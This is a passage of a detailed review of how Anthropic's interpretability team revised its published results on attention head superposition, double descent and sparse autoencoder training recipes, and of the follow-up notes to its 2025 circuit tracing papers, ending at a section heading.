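| No | [2] | Raises [5] | Lowers [5] equally | No preference |

Softmax never gives a token exactly zero attention, so the solution is exact only in the limit, but the error shrinks fast as the gap between attention scores grows. If head 1's score for [0] is ten points above its score for the present token, head 1 cancels less than 0.005% of head 0's prediction.

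Two heads can handle a large number of skip-trigrams this way, because each new one needs an extra entry in each head's table rather than an extra head. The comparison in May between the number of skip-trigrams and the number of heads therefore gave the false impression that the models had run out of heads.

In head 1, the token [0] changes the prediction only by drawing attention away from the present token. This competition for attention is the effect at issue in the earlier dispute over skip-trigrams. The team already knew of it in May, and had listed the critic's example among interesting outside work in the same update as the attention note.

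The second head may also be necessary only in the toy model. Head 0 uses only the current token, so it does the job of the bigram term in an ordinary one-layer transformer. If a bigram term made the predictions, one head would be enough to cancel them when [0] is missing. The team gave its toy models "trivial" embeddings, which presumably prevented them from learning bigrams outside the heads.

Models trained on the task don't divide the work as neatly as in the table. Each head handles some of the skip-trigrams, so presumably each predicts in some cases and cancels in others. This would explain the diagrams from May, since every skip-trigram would then involve two heads, one making the prediction and the other removing it.

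Conerly, Jermyn and Olah wrote that they "no longer feel certain" that attention head superposition was the best description of their example, at least in the strict sense of features as directions in activation space. They could have put it more strongly. In ordinary superposition, features share too few dimensions, and the resulting interference causes errors. The two-head solution depends on interference and has no error. The update is a reinterpretation because the diagrams are still accurate, but it comes close to an erratum because the supposed shortage of heads did not exist. By the dates in Anthropic's feed, the correction came 55 days after the original publication.

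### An outside project and its critic

Lauren Greenspan and Keith Wynroe, two researchers outside Anthropic, had started a project based on the May note. They knew about the July reinterpretation and proposed a different task that might push heads into superposition. Each sequence used numbers from 0 to 11 and ended in 0. Exactly two of the earlier tokens were between 1 and 4, and the correct next token depended on which two numbers they were. There are ten possible pairs, counting repeats such as 3 and 3.

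A model with two heads solved the task perfectly. Each head attended to whichever of the tokens 1 to 4 stood highest in a fixed ranking, and the two rankings ran in opposite directions:

- Head 0: 2, then 3, then 4, then 1
- Head 1: 1, then 4, then 3, then 2

Suppose the sequence contains 3 and 4. Head 0 attends to 3, which it does only when there is no 2, so it raises the answers for 3 paired with 1, 3 or 4. Head 1 attends to 4, which rules out a 1, so it raises the answers for 4 paired with 2, 3 or 4. The pair 3 and 4 is the only one that both heads support.

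Greenspan and Wynroe called this computation in superposition. A commenter replied that one head could do the same job by attending equally to both tokens, with each token adding to the scores of the pairs that contain it. If a token adds two points to each mixed pair that contains it and three to the pair that repeats it, the sequence with 3 and 4 gives four points to the right answer and at most three to any other. Greenspan and Wynroe had themselves noticed that one head was enough if it had at least four dimensions, so again the model had enough heads.

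More generally, the commenter argued that a computation can be spread across several heads without being in superposition. It may just be a division of labour that training happened to find, and researchers who don't yet understand the algorithm can easily mistake one for the other. The commenter thought the May note had made this mistake and credited the team with pointing it out in July. One of the project's two authors later accepted most of the criticism, but added that a model with two one-dimensional heads also solved the task perfectly, and that this version did seem to depend on the opposed rankings.

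### Five features in two heads

The team's next toy model avoids this objection because the researchers fixed the number of features in advance. In the January 2024 update, Jermyn, Olah and Conerly built five attention heads with random weights and treated them as the true "attentional features". They then trained a model with only two heads to reproduce the combined output of the five. The model received the five attention patterns and had to blend them into two, using the same weights to blend the five OV matrices into two.

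Suppose feature i has attention pattern Aᵢ and OV matrix Wᵢ, and mᵢ is the pair of numbers that sets its share in each of the two heads. Multiplying everything out, the model's output before a final ReLU is

Σᵢ Σⱼ (mᵢ · mⱼ) Aᵢ X Wⱼ

where X holds the activations at each token. To match the target, mᵢ · mⱼ should be 1 when i and j are the same and 0 otherwise. The unwanted terms are interference, in which one feature's attention pattern moves another feature's information. Five arrows in a plane can't all be at right angles to each other, so some interference is unavoidable.

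The original toy model of superposition has the same structure, with the products of feature directions in place of mᵢ · mⱼ, so it is not surprising that the researchers found a "strongly reminiscent" geometry when they plotted the five pairs of numbers. They tended to see it only when the OV matrices were sparse, which makes sense because sparse matrices write to few places and seldom to the same ones.

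This is a much better example of superposition than the one from May, because there is no neat two-head solution to discover later. But it is also less like a real transformer. The model never scores tokens or applies softmax, so it leaves out the step that had misled the team the first time. The example shows that heads can hold features in superposition, but not that heads in language models do. The researchers referred readers to their earlier discussion but didn't mention that they had come to doubt their first example.

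### The search in language models

By 2025 the team was testing real models, and in April Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues reported in *Progress on Attention* that they had found "significant evidence" of attention superposition. They had first tried to train a wide layer with many simple heads to imitate an ordinary attention layer. This produced some interpretable heads, but the results were messy and they couldn't fix the training problems, so they turned to smaller experiments.

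The most relevant experiment used a *multitoken transcoder*, a network that detects features at each token, moves them to later tokens and uses them to predict a layer's output. It moves each feature using a learned mixture of the original heads' attention patterns, as in the January 2024 toy model, rather than learning its own patterns. The researchers trained such networks with 100,000 features on an 18-layer transformer and compared them with a version in which each feature could use only one head.

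The single-head version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. Its features also looked worse, more often linking unrelated tokens. If each attentional feature belonged to one head, the restriction should have made little difference.

The evidence is still indirect. A restricted network usually does somewhat worse than a flexible one, and the flexible network can mix heads in ways the original model may never use. In the body of the post, Jermyn and colleagues called the result a "moderate update" toward superposition, which seems fairer than the description in their summary. They also found signs that features extend across layers. A sparse autoencoder trained on two layers together needed roughly half as many active features as two separate autoencoders with the same error.

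Another group reached a similar conclusion that month. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced each attention layer with many small heads, few of them active at any token. In Pythia-160M, a small public model, they replaced the 12 heads in each layer with about 6,000, of which 64 are active at a time. They estimated that about 25% of the learned units were spread across several original heads. One such unit, which predicts a repeated "you", drew almost equally on two heads in the same layer. They cited the team's five-feature toy model as a direct demonstration of attention superposition, but it demonstrates this only in a case that the researchers constructed for the purpose.

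A year later, Anthropic's researchers were more cautious. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) wrote that they suspected some features were spread across heads but had "no confirmed example in a real LLM". They wanted an example of a behaviour that makes little sense in any single head and becomes clear only when several are viewed together. The "you" unit probably doesn't qualify, because each of its heads performs recognisable induction on its own. The researchers also doubted whether past toy models, including the team's own, had captured anything that happens in real heads.

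Jermyn co-authored the May 2023 note and also worked on *HeadVis*, so the newer view comes partly from someone who did the earlier work. The disagreement with *Progress on Attention* is mostly about the standard of evidence. A statistical advantage for features that use several heads makes superposition more likely, but it doesn't identify a specific case to inspect.

Luger and colleagues added a distinction that the May note had lacked. A neuron writes in only one direction, so if it has several unrelated meanings, other neurons are needed to distinguish them. But a head can write in many directions, so it can perform several unrelated jobs without superposition. They found a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that seemed to do three jobs: linking the two halves of a year such as 1776, linking the pieces of long words, and measuring the width of a line of text. They couldn't tell whether superposition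 was involved.

The mechanism behind the July 2023 solution is also still hard to detect. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) developed a method that breaks the attention score between two tokens into contributions from pairs of features. The method explains why a token gets a high score, but not directly why it scores higher than the others, so researchers have to look for effects that depend on this comparison by hand. Head 1 in the July solution depends on such a comparison, since it attends to [0] if present and otherwise to the current token. Luger and colleagues said they would like to count rules of the form "attend to A if present, otherwise B" in real models, and noted that studying one pair of tokens at a time can't reveal them.

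### The unexplained middle of the double descent paper

The July update also reinterpreted a result from *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*. In the paper's simplest toy models, Henighan and colleagues compressed each data point, which had 10,000 features with about ten active, into two numbers. Models trained on small datasets memorised the data points and arranged them in a circle, while those trained on large datasets learned a few of the underlying features.

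In between, the plots showed no tidy arrangement of data points or features. The authors called this range "messier and harder to interpret". In July the team placed it at roughly 1,000 to 10,000 samples.

This worried the team because its whole approach assumes that networks represent things as linear features, often in superposition. If such a small model didn't fit that description, it might be a genuine counterexample, so Jermyn, Olah and Henighan kept working on it.

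They suspected a problem with the training. The *learning rate* sets the size of the steps training takes when adjusting a model's weights. If the steps are too large, the model can jump over a good solution, and if they are too small, it may get stuck in a poor one or run out of time. The 2023 paper had used one schedule, in which the rate rose to 0.001 over the first 2,500 steps and then fell to zero by step 50,000. In some experiments the authors had also trained several models from different random starts and kept the best. This protects against an unlucky start but doesn't help much if the schedule is unsuitable.

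For the July update, the researchers trained models with a variety of learning rates and compared their *training loss*, the error on the data they had learned from. The best possible solution can't be observed directly, but a run that ends with a higher loss than another on the same data must have stopped short of it. In the middle range, the models with the lowest losses had memorised the data, so the messy models came from training that had failed to find a better available solution, not from a third strategy.

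The best achievable loss for a dataset of size T is then the lower of two curves:

L(T) = min( L_memorise(T), L_generalise(T) )

The curves crossed at about 500,000 samples, where the best solution switches abruptly from memorising to generalising. The slope of the loss jumps at that point, though the loss itself doesn't, so the researchers called the switch a first-order phase transition, the physicists' term for changes such as melting.

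As the dataset grew past about 1,000 samples, the best models also gradually shifted from memorising individual data points to memorising clusters of similar ones. The researchers attributed this to samples in smaller datasets having no features in common. That is only roughly true with the original paper's settings, where two samples share a feature about 1% of the time, so each sample in a set of 1,000 overlaps with about ten others. The overlaps are slight, which may be why the change was gradual.

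### How much of the paper the artefact affects

The team described the middle range as the artefact, but its own figures suggest that the problem extends further. The original models were already learning general features with 10,000 samples, although memorising would have given a lower training loss up to about 500,000. Over most of that range, the models that generalised had therefore also missed the best solution, even though their results looked sensible.

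This affects a comment beneath the paper. Jermyn, then an independent researcher, had found that models began to learn general features once each feature had appeared about ten times in the data. At 500,000 samples, each feature appears about 500 times. Jermyn's rule therefore seems to describe when ordinary training finds the features rather than when they become the best solution.

Jermyn had also noted in the comments that some models trained on 10,000 samples briefly learned general features and then lost them before training ended. This would be expected if memorising gave a lower loss and some runs were slowly moving toward it. Runs getting stuck in different places could also help explain the large gap between Jermyn's errors in the middle range and the paper's, though the July update doesn't discuss the gap.

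The paper's main claim still seems to hold. Henighan and colleagues had asked whether double descent, in which more data temporarily makes a model worse on new examples, might come from training difficulties or from using only two dimensions. They repeated the experiment with more dimensions, where training was more consistent, and still found double descent. The July researchers also attributed the failed training to the low number of dimensions and expected much less of it in realistic models. But they discussed only training loss, so it isn't clear how performance on new examples would change with the amount of data in the better-trained two-dimensional models.

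The figure of 500,000 is also provisional, because the lowest loss found so far may not be the lowest possible, and a better search could move the crossing point in either direction. The researchers wrote that the model could be "fully understood" as linear features in superposition. That is a strong conclusion for a short note, especially one that rescues the authors' preferred theory, but the lower loss supports it well for the messy range. The correction came 194 days after the paper. The outsider who had reported the discrepancies had joined the team by then and is the note's first author.

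### What readers of the original pages see

Neither original has a notice pointing to the July 2023 update. A March 2026 copy of the May 2023 page shows the attention note in its first form, with no mention of the two-head solution beside it. The page warns that mistakes are very possible, but the warning applies equally to about a dozen items, so readers can't tell from it which one the team came to doubt.

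The omission on the double descent paper is more serious, because readers have more reason to rely on a full paper. In a copy from November 2026, the middle range is still unexplained, and the authors still blame a difference in settings in their reply to Jermyn. The comments section has an entry called "Optimization Failures in 2D", but it covers only the two-circle pattern in small datasets, so a reader could easily mistake that pattern for the full extent of the training problem.

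Anthropic's feed doesn't mention the two changed results either. It describes the July update only as a collection of small updates from the team, the same description it gives for May. Subscribers had to open the update and recognise the results to learn that they had changed.

The team did later use forward notices. In the January 2024 update, a note on "ghost grads", a method for reviving inactive units in sparse autoencoders, now opens with two short sentences stating that the team's views have changed and referring readers to the March 2024 update.

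## Changing advice on training sparse autoencoders, 2024 to 2025

Between January 2024 and January 2025, Anthropic's interpretability team published several recipes for training sparse autoencoders and later dropped parts of them, in one case within four weeks. The notice about ghost grads dates from this period. By the time the team dropped the advice, other groups had built it into their own code, and some were still using it in 2025.

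### What the training rewards

In April 2024, Conerly and colleagues computed an autoencoder's reconstruction x̂ of the activations x at one token, and the loss that training reduces, as follows:

f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e), then x̂ = W_d f + b_d

loss = average of [ ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖ ]

where fᵢ is the strength of feature i and dᵢ, a column of W_d, is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. The first term in the loss is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, known as an L1 penalty, which charges for each active feature in proportion to its strength. Without it, the autoencoder could use thousands of features for every token, and few of them would mean anything individually.

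Including the length ‖dᵢ‖ in the penalty stops the autoencoder from lowering the penalty just by rescaling. A feature with strength 2 and a direction of length 1 adds exactly as much to the reconstruction as one with strength 0.2 and a direction of length 10. If the penalty counted only strength, the second version would incur a tenth of the penalty. The team's October 2023 paper, *Towards Monosemanticity*, prevented this by fixing every direction at length 1. Conerly and colleagues thought that letting the lengths vary and including them in the penalty was their most important change since then.

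The penalty also produces *dead features*, which never activate but still use computing power. It lowers a feature's activation whenever the feature is active, and this can make the input to the ReLU negative for every token. The output is then always zero, and small changes to the feature's weights don't affect it, so training gives the feature no signal to recover.

In February 2024, Templeton, Batson and Henighan used this process to explain an oddity in the October paper. In very wide autoencoders, most features hardly ever activated and had no obvious meaning. Neel Nanda had replicated this and found that these features all responded to nearly the same pattern, even in separately trained autoencoders, although their output directions seemed random. The pattern could have been important in the language model.

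The three researchers suggested the autoencoder as a possible explanation instead. The autoencoder subtracted a learned constant, the *pre-encoder bias*, from the activations before encoding them, so neurons that were usually inactive supplied a steady nonzero input. A dying feature could reduce its own activation by weighting those inputs negatively, and all the dying features did this in the same way. Experiments on larger models gave this explanation some support.

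### Ghost grads and a helpful bug

The team's first remedy was *resampling*, which periodically gives dead features new weights aimed at data that the autoencoder reconstructs badly. On 23 January 2024, Jermyn and Templeton recommended ghost grads instead. The method adds a second calculation to training:

1. Run the autoencoder as usual and record the residual, the part of x it failed to rebuild.
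2. Run only the features that have not activated for 2 million tokens, with an exponential function in place of the ReLU.
3. Scale their combined output to half the length of the residual.
4. Add the squared error between this output and the residual to the loss, after rescaling it to the size of the ordinary reconstruction error.

The exponential lets dead features recover. A ReLU outputs zero for inputs of both −3 and −2.9, but the exponential outputs about 0.050 and 0.055, so the change in input affects the loss. Step 3 keeps the dead features' output too small to explain the residual, so training tends to raise their inputs until they activate normally.

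Jermyn and Templeton reported that ghost grads left few or no dead features and did at least as well as resampling for the same number of live features, but they gave no figures for the comparison. They argued that ghost grads were often worthwhile despite roughly doubling the compute, because more than half the features in a very large autoencoder could die even with resampling. Half is the break-even point because training a million live features with ghost grads takes as much compute as training two million with resampling, of which a million die.

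A month later, Conerly reported that a bug in the team's code had marked every feature as dead at the start of training, so ghost grads applied to all of them. Fixing the bug made the training loss worse. Conerly also said the team had become less confident in ghost grads, which had helped a lot on one-layer models but made little difference in early tests on larger ones.

The recipe published in January therefore differed slightly from the one the team had run, and outsiders who followed it would have got a worse method. Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, which appeared between Anthropic's March and April updates, gives a likely explanation for why. Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked out that the push on each dead feature was inversely proportional to the number of dead features, so a single dead feature would be pushed 10,000 times as hard as each of 10,000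 dead features. Treating every feature as dead, as the bug did, would weaken the push on each.

Rajamanoharan found that the original version of ghost grads usually did worse than resampling, on models from one layer to 2.8 billion parameters. He compared how much of the language model's performance the autoencoders preserved for a given number of active features, which was a different test from Jermyn and Templeton's. When he multiplied the ghost grads loss by the fraction of features that were dead, the method became competitive with resampling, and applying it to every feature at the start no longer helped.

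He also capped the exponential at 1, which fixed a fault that occasionally destabilized training. Without the cap, if a supposedly dead feature suddenly had an input of 10, the exponential turned it into about 22,000. Even so, Google DeepMind kept resampling as its default.

### The February list and the March reversal

The same February update listed improvements to training. One was to switch off momentum, the subject of Goh's article, by setting beta1 to 0 in the Adam training algorithm. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) gives fewer dead features in larger autoencoders as the reason. The update also recommended pruning, which removes weak features after training, and allowing feature vectors to have a length of less than 1.

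On 21 March, 27 days later, Templeton, Conerly and two colleagues wrote in the March 2024 update that several earlier recommendations, including ghost grads, the beta1 setting and pruning, no longer gave meaningful improvements. They had fixed bugs and changed other parts of their training, which made those recommendations unnecessary. They planned to publish the new setup after vetting it further.

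For the next 36 days, readers knew that the old advice no longer helped in a new setup, but they couldn't see that setup. People still using the old setup had no reason to abandon the advice. Rajamanoharan had read the March update and still made beta1 = 0 the default at Google DeepMind, because it improved results in some of his tests and worsened them in none. He found no benefit from allowing shorter directions or from dropping the pre-encoder bias.

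The February list now opens with an undated notice: "Our views on Beta1 and Pruning have changed. See the March 2024 update." The notice is well placed, since readers see it before the advice, but it makes the old settings sound mistaken. Only readers who follow the link learn that those settings had helped under earlier conditions.

The link also doesn't help someone who wants to train an autoencoder, because it leads to the March update, which withdraws the advice without replacing it and has no notice pointing to the April recipe. The February notice also doesn't mention the limit on the length of feature directions, which the team dropped in April.

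### The April recipe at a larger scale

On 26 April 2024, Conerly and colleagues published the promised setup. They set beta1 to 0.9. They used neither resampling nor ghost grads, because fewer than 1% of their features were dead at the end of training. They counted a feature as dead if it had not activated for 10 million samples.

Their evidence was better than January's. They had tested changes on transformers of several sizes, looking for ones that consistently cut the loss by at least 1% or simplified training at about the same loss. They gave results for nine autoencoders, each with 131,072 features. In a one-layer model with λ = 5, for example, about 39 features were active at a time, and the autoencoder preserved 96.4% of the performance at stake. The researchers warned that they had not tested every choice separately and that a low loss was not their real goal, but they reported no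 problems with dictionaries of up to several million features.

Less than four weeks later, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) described three autoencoders trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. It referred readers to the April update for the method and used the same 10-million threshold for dead features.

| Features | Dead | Live features, roughly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
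| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

The largest dictionary had eight times as many features as the middle one but only about four times as many live ones. Even the middle one was within the range that the April note had described as trouble-free. The 1% figure may well have been right for the models tested in April, and Conerly and colleagues had warned that how they set the starting weights might cause trouble in larger dictionaries. But that figure was their stated reason for leaving out a treatment for dead features, and it didn't hold for the team's flagship experiment.

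Templeton and colleagues reported the new proportions and expected better training to reduce them. But the April page has no notice about them, so a reader who finds the recipe there could reasonably conclude that the team had solved the problem.

By the January argument, a dictionary with 65% dead features has well over the share needed to justify doubling the compute to use ghost grads. But that argument holds only if ghost grads work at this scale, and Conerly's early tests on larger models had been discouraging.

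### New activation functions and the January 2025 note

An L1 penalty also causes *shrinkage*. The penalty grows with activation strength, so the autoencoder makes activations weaker than an accurate reconstruction requires. In June 2024, the team tested two designs from other groups that address this problem. A TopK autoencoder keeps the k strongest features at each token and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no L1 penalty. A gated autoencoder chooses the features and sets their strengths in separate calculations, and the penalty applies only to the first. Anthropic's *circuits updates june 2024* (2024) presented the work as preliminary.

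The recipe that Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues published on 27 January 2025 used neither design. They used JumpReLU, a method from Rajamanoharan and colleagues in which each feature has a learned threshold and outputs zero below it. They also added a small penalty on features that don't activate, and found it extremely helpful against dead features. Like ghost grads, this penalty is meant to push inactive features to change, but it doesn't require running the autoencoder a second time.

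More surprisingly, they replaced the L1 penalty with one based on the tanh function, which levels off as activations grow. With their settings, raising a feature's strength from 1 to 2 increases the penalty by less than 0.1% but would double an L1 penalty. Jermyn, Templeton and colleagues had tried a tanh penalty in February 2024. It gave better reconstructions, but the features were much harder to interpret and some were active more than 10% of the time, so they concluded that the approach "no longer seems promising".

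Learned thresholds may have solved that problem, but Conerly and colleagues didn't discuss it when they adopted the penalty. The February page has no notice of the change, so a reader could find the team's reasons for rejecting the penalty and never learn that it later became part of the standard recipe.

### The wrong starting weights

The January 2025 note has a correction beneath the authors' names. The page originally gave the range for the starting values of W_d as U(−1/n, 1/n), where U means a random number drawn evenly from the range and n is the number of input dimensions. The correct range is U(−1/√n, 1/√n).

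Without the square root, every starting weight is too small by a factor of √n. A number drawn uniformly between −a and a has an average square of a²/3, so a direction with n entries has a typical length of a√(n/3). With n = 768, that length is about 0.58 under the correct formula and about 0.02 under the faulty one. When an autoencoder reconstructs its own input, the recipe sets W_e to a copy of W_d scaled by a fixed factor, so the encoder's weights would also be about 28 times too small.

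It isn't clear how much harm this would do, and the team published no comparison of the two versions. Adam usually changes a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, and the note's default rate is 0.0002. The correct weights for n = 768 go up to about 0.036, so training could cover the gap in a few hundred steps. But the team thought the starting biases were important for avoiding dead features, so a poor start might do lasting damage.

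The notice shows both formulas, which lets readers check their own code in seconds. It is undated, so someone who copied the recipe can't tell from the notice whether they did so before the correction. Anthropic's feed has an entry for the update but none for the correction, so people who had saved the page or got the formula from a colleague would learn of the mistake only if they went back to the page or someone told them.

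The team handled a later change better. In October 2025, Bhargava, Gurnee and colleagues proposed initializing the weights with a noisy version of real activations. In their largest autoencoder, with 524,000 features, this reduced the number of active features by about 17% and the reconstruction error by about 4%. Ten days after publication, they added a dated edit thanking Lee Sharkey for pointing out earlier work on the same idea. The January recipe doesn't link to this method, though a link would help its readers.

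At least one other formula in the January note looks wrong. The penalty on inactive features is

λ_P Σᵢ ReLU(threshold − fᵢ) ‖dᵢ‖

where fᵢ is the feature's output after JumpReLU. For an inactive feature, fᵢ is exactly zero, however far its input lies below the threshold. Read literally, the formula can lower the threshold but can't push up the feature's input. Thresholds are always positive, so a feature whose input is always negative would stay dead. The team called this term the "pre-act loss", which suggests that they meant the input to JumpReLU instead of its output.

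The note also gives W_d dimensions that don't fit the rest of the equations. That error is fairly harmless because code with those dimensions would fail at once. Code with the faulty penalty would run, though, and its user might conclude that the penalty doesn't work well.

### Who used the old advice

A group's autoencoders could differ a good deal depending on which month's update it had followed.

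| Part of the recipe | January and February 2024 | April 2024 | January 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treatment of dead features | Ghost grads | None | Small penalty on inactive features |
| Adam's beta1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Length of feature directions | At most 1 | Free, but counted in the penalty | Free, but counted in the penalty |
| Activation function | ReLU | ReLU | JumpReLU |
| Sparsity penalty | L1 | L1 | tanh |

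*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (May 2024) is the clearest case of a paper using outdated advice. Its researchers used ghost grads, set beta1 to 0 and pruned features after training, all of which Anthropic's team had stopped recommending in March. They trained 48 autoencoders on GPT-2 Small for 20 hours each, about 960 GPU hours in total. They may have started before the March update, and the settings may have suited their setup, so the time wasn't necessarily wasted.

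Other groups combined advice from different periods. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) combines Anthropic's April 2024 penalty and data scaling with beta1 = 0 and Rajamanoharan's version of ghost grads. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a large open collection of autoencoders from Google DeepMind, follows the April advice to initialize W_e as the transpose of W_d, but sets beta1 to 0 and fixes feature directions at length 1. Google DeepMind had tested at least the beta1 setting itself.

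One open-source training library offered ghost grads as an option and later removed it along with other old and little-used settings. It now always includes the length of a feature's direction in the L1 penalty, as the April recipe does.

*Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) still uses a modified form of ghost grads by default. In the paper's experiments, removing it sharply increased the number of dead features and worsened test scores. This shows that the idea can still help outside Anthropic's setup, but not that it beats the later recipes, because the comparison was with no treatment.

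The results may have been mixed because features die in more than one way. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) distinguishes features that die because of where the activations lie from those that die because of how training proceeds. Ghost grads partly helped with the second problem on some models but not with the first. Subtracting the average activation fixed the first, and on the protein model ESM3 it raised the number of live features from about 1,400 to roughly 5,000 out of 8,192. Whether a group found ghost grads useful could therefore depend on which problem its model had.

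Dead features were still common in 2026. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that about 20% of features are dead in standard ReLU autoencoders with only about 4,000 features. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (October 2026) lists ghost grads among the remedies but doesn't mention that the team that developed the method had moved on from it.

Some readers passed on the changes. By May 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* described ghost grads as suboptimal, citing Rajamanoharan's tests and Anthropic's April update. It also gave both the old and the new advice on beta1. In a later training guide, Sam Stevens recommended the team's way of scaling the data but found no clear consensus on Adam's settings.

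### Whether early sharing was worth it

Early publication did help other researchers, and in the case of ghost grads it produced knowledge that Anthropic's team hadn't had. In February, Conerly admitted that the team didn't understand well why or when the method helped. Within about two months, Rajamanoharan had found a flaw in its scaling, a plausible reason for the bug's benefit and a cure for the unstable training. If the team had waited until it was sure of the method, it would probably never have published it, since its own interest lasted only two months. (Whether sparse autoencoders are useful enough to justify all this tuning is a separate question.)

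The changing advice mainly hurt groups that copied the settings without testing them. Google DeepMind could run its own comparisons on several models, but a small group with one GPU is more likely to copy a recipe unchanged. It also can't easily update one setting at a time, because the settings depend on each other. Beta1 = 0 reduced dead features in one setup and made no difference in the next, and Anthropic's team hadn't tested every part of its later recipes separately.

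Those readers needed to know which setup each piece of advice applied to. In January 2024, a sentence describing the models tested would have made it clear that ghost grads might not work on larger ones. In the later notices, the team could have linked to the April recipe and explained that the old settings had helped with the old training process. It had all this information at the time.

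## Follow-up notes on the 2025 circuit tracing papers

On 27 March 2025, Anthropic's team published two papers on how features in a language model work together to produce an answer. No follow-up withdraws a result from either paper. The team's later notes filled the largest gap in the method and supported one of the findings, but a note by Olah and a critique from outside Anthropic gave reasons to trust the method less.

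### How circuit tracing works

A sparse autoencoder finds features in a layer's activations but doesn't show how the model computed them. A *transcoder* predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, using a few active features. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) reported that transcoders did at least as well as sparse autoencoders on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

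Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a *cross-layer transcoder*, in which each feature reads from one layer but can help to predict the output of that layer and every later one:

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ), then ŷ_ℓ = Σ D_kℓ a_k, summed over all layers k up to ℓ

Here x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a_ℓ contains the activations of that layer's features, and ŷ_ℓ is the predicted MLP output. E and D are learned weight matrices. The team trained these weights using JumpReLU and a tanh penalty, as in its January 2025 method for autoencoders.

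Researchers build a *replacement model* by substituting the transcoder for the MLP layers. To study a single prompt, they fix the attention patterns and the rescaling of activations at their values in the original model, and add back whatever the transcoder failed to predict, so that the output matches the original exactly. Each feature's effect on a later feature is then its strength times a fixed weight, so the effects can be summed. An *attribution graph* shows these effects as arrows running from the words of the prompt to the answer. Researchers then prune the graph, typically removing about nine-tenths of the nodes and losing about 20% of the behaviour explained.

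Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "say a capital" features to produce "Austin". To check this in Haiku itself, they suppressed the Texas features and activated California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also had direct arrows from Dallas to Austin, so they concluded that Haiku used a shortcut alongside the two-step reasoning.

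The researchers also found planning in rhyming poems. Features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the line ending in that word. When they injected a different planned word in 25 poems, the model ended the line with it 70% of the time.

### The limits stated in March 2025

Both papers report that the method often fails. The examples Lindsey and colleagues present are successful cases, but they got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried and found planned words in only about half of the poems.

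| Largest transcoder | 18-layer research model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Features | 10 million | 30 million |
| Active features per token | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases. The test left out easy tokens, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text. The unexplained part of a prompt appears in the graph as "error nodes", which have no inputs to trace. When a request for malware had scrambled spelling, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, and the researchers couldn't find out why Haiku refused.

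A second problem is *mechanistic faithfulness*, or whether the replacement model reaches its outputs in the same way as the original. Ameisen and colleagues made the same small changes inside both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions), but the differences grew over the following layers.

Suppressing a feature is also a weaker check than it looks, because a direct arrow between two features is almost certain to pass when attention is fixed. The real evidence comes from effects further downstream and from changes in the model's answer, such as a switch to "Sacramento".

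The largest gap in the attribution graphs was that they did not explain attention. When a text mentions Aunt Sally and later stops after "Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph shows that it did so because "Sally" appeared earlier, but not why the model attended to that word, even though the 2021 work on induction heads could already explain this. Ameisen and colleagues called their graphs "essentially useless" in many such cases.

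### Attention patterns in the July 2025 follow-up

On 31 July, 126 days after the two papers, Kamath and colleagues published their method of splitting attention scores into contributions from pairs of features, which was meant to fill this gap:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ qᵢ kⱼ (vᵢᵀ W_QK vⱼ) + terms for biases and errors

where qᵢ is the strength of feature i at the current token, kⱼ is the strength of feature j at the earlier one, and each v is a feature's direction. The researchers also calculated how much each head contributed to each arrow in the graph, so they could tell which heads' scores needed explaining.

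In the Aunt Sally example, the important heads attended to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from these heads' input at "Sally", Haiku stopped repeating the name and suggested common aunts' names instead. They had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of all heads, possibly because other heads compensate when some stop attending to the name.

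The method also supported two guesses from March. For a French prompt asking for the opposite of "petit", the first graph had arrows from "small" to "large" but didn't explain the change. The team had suspected that some heads reverse a word's meaning. Kamath and colleagues traced the arrows to a limited group of heads that were guided partly by "opposite" features. Suppressing those features made Haiku produce synonyms of "petit". In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the heads attended to the option with "correct answer" features, and moving those features to another option changed the answer. Error nodes obscured how Haiku identified 1945 as correct.

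To check whether a banana is yellow, Haiku used some attention heads that responded when the object and colour matched and others that responded when they didn't. Swapping a "yellow" feature for a "red" one in these heads' inputs changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers had expected Haiku to recall the banana's colour first and then compare it with the one in the question.

The July paper extends the earlier method but loses some of its linearity. The researchers built the new graphs from sparse autoencoders because the alternatives they tried left too much error. As a result, effects that pass through MLP layers are no longer linear, which was a main reason for using transcoders. The new graphs can explain attention, but their other arrows may hold only for the exact prompt being traced.

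Labels for heads need similar care. Kamath and colleagues warned that a head's label described its role on one prompt, and Luger and colleagues noted in 2026 that heads can behave quite differently on a broad range of text.

### Olah's example of a transcoder that memorises

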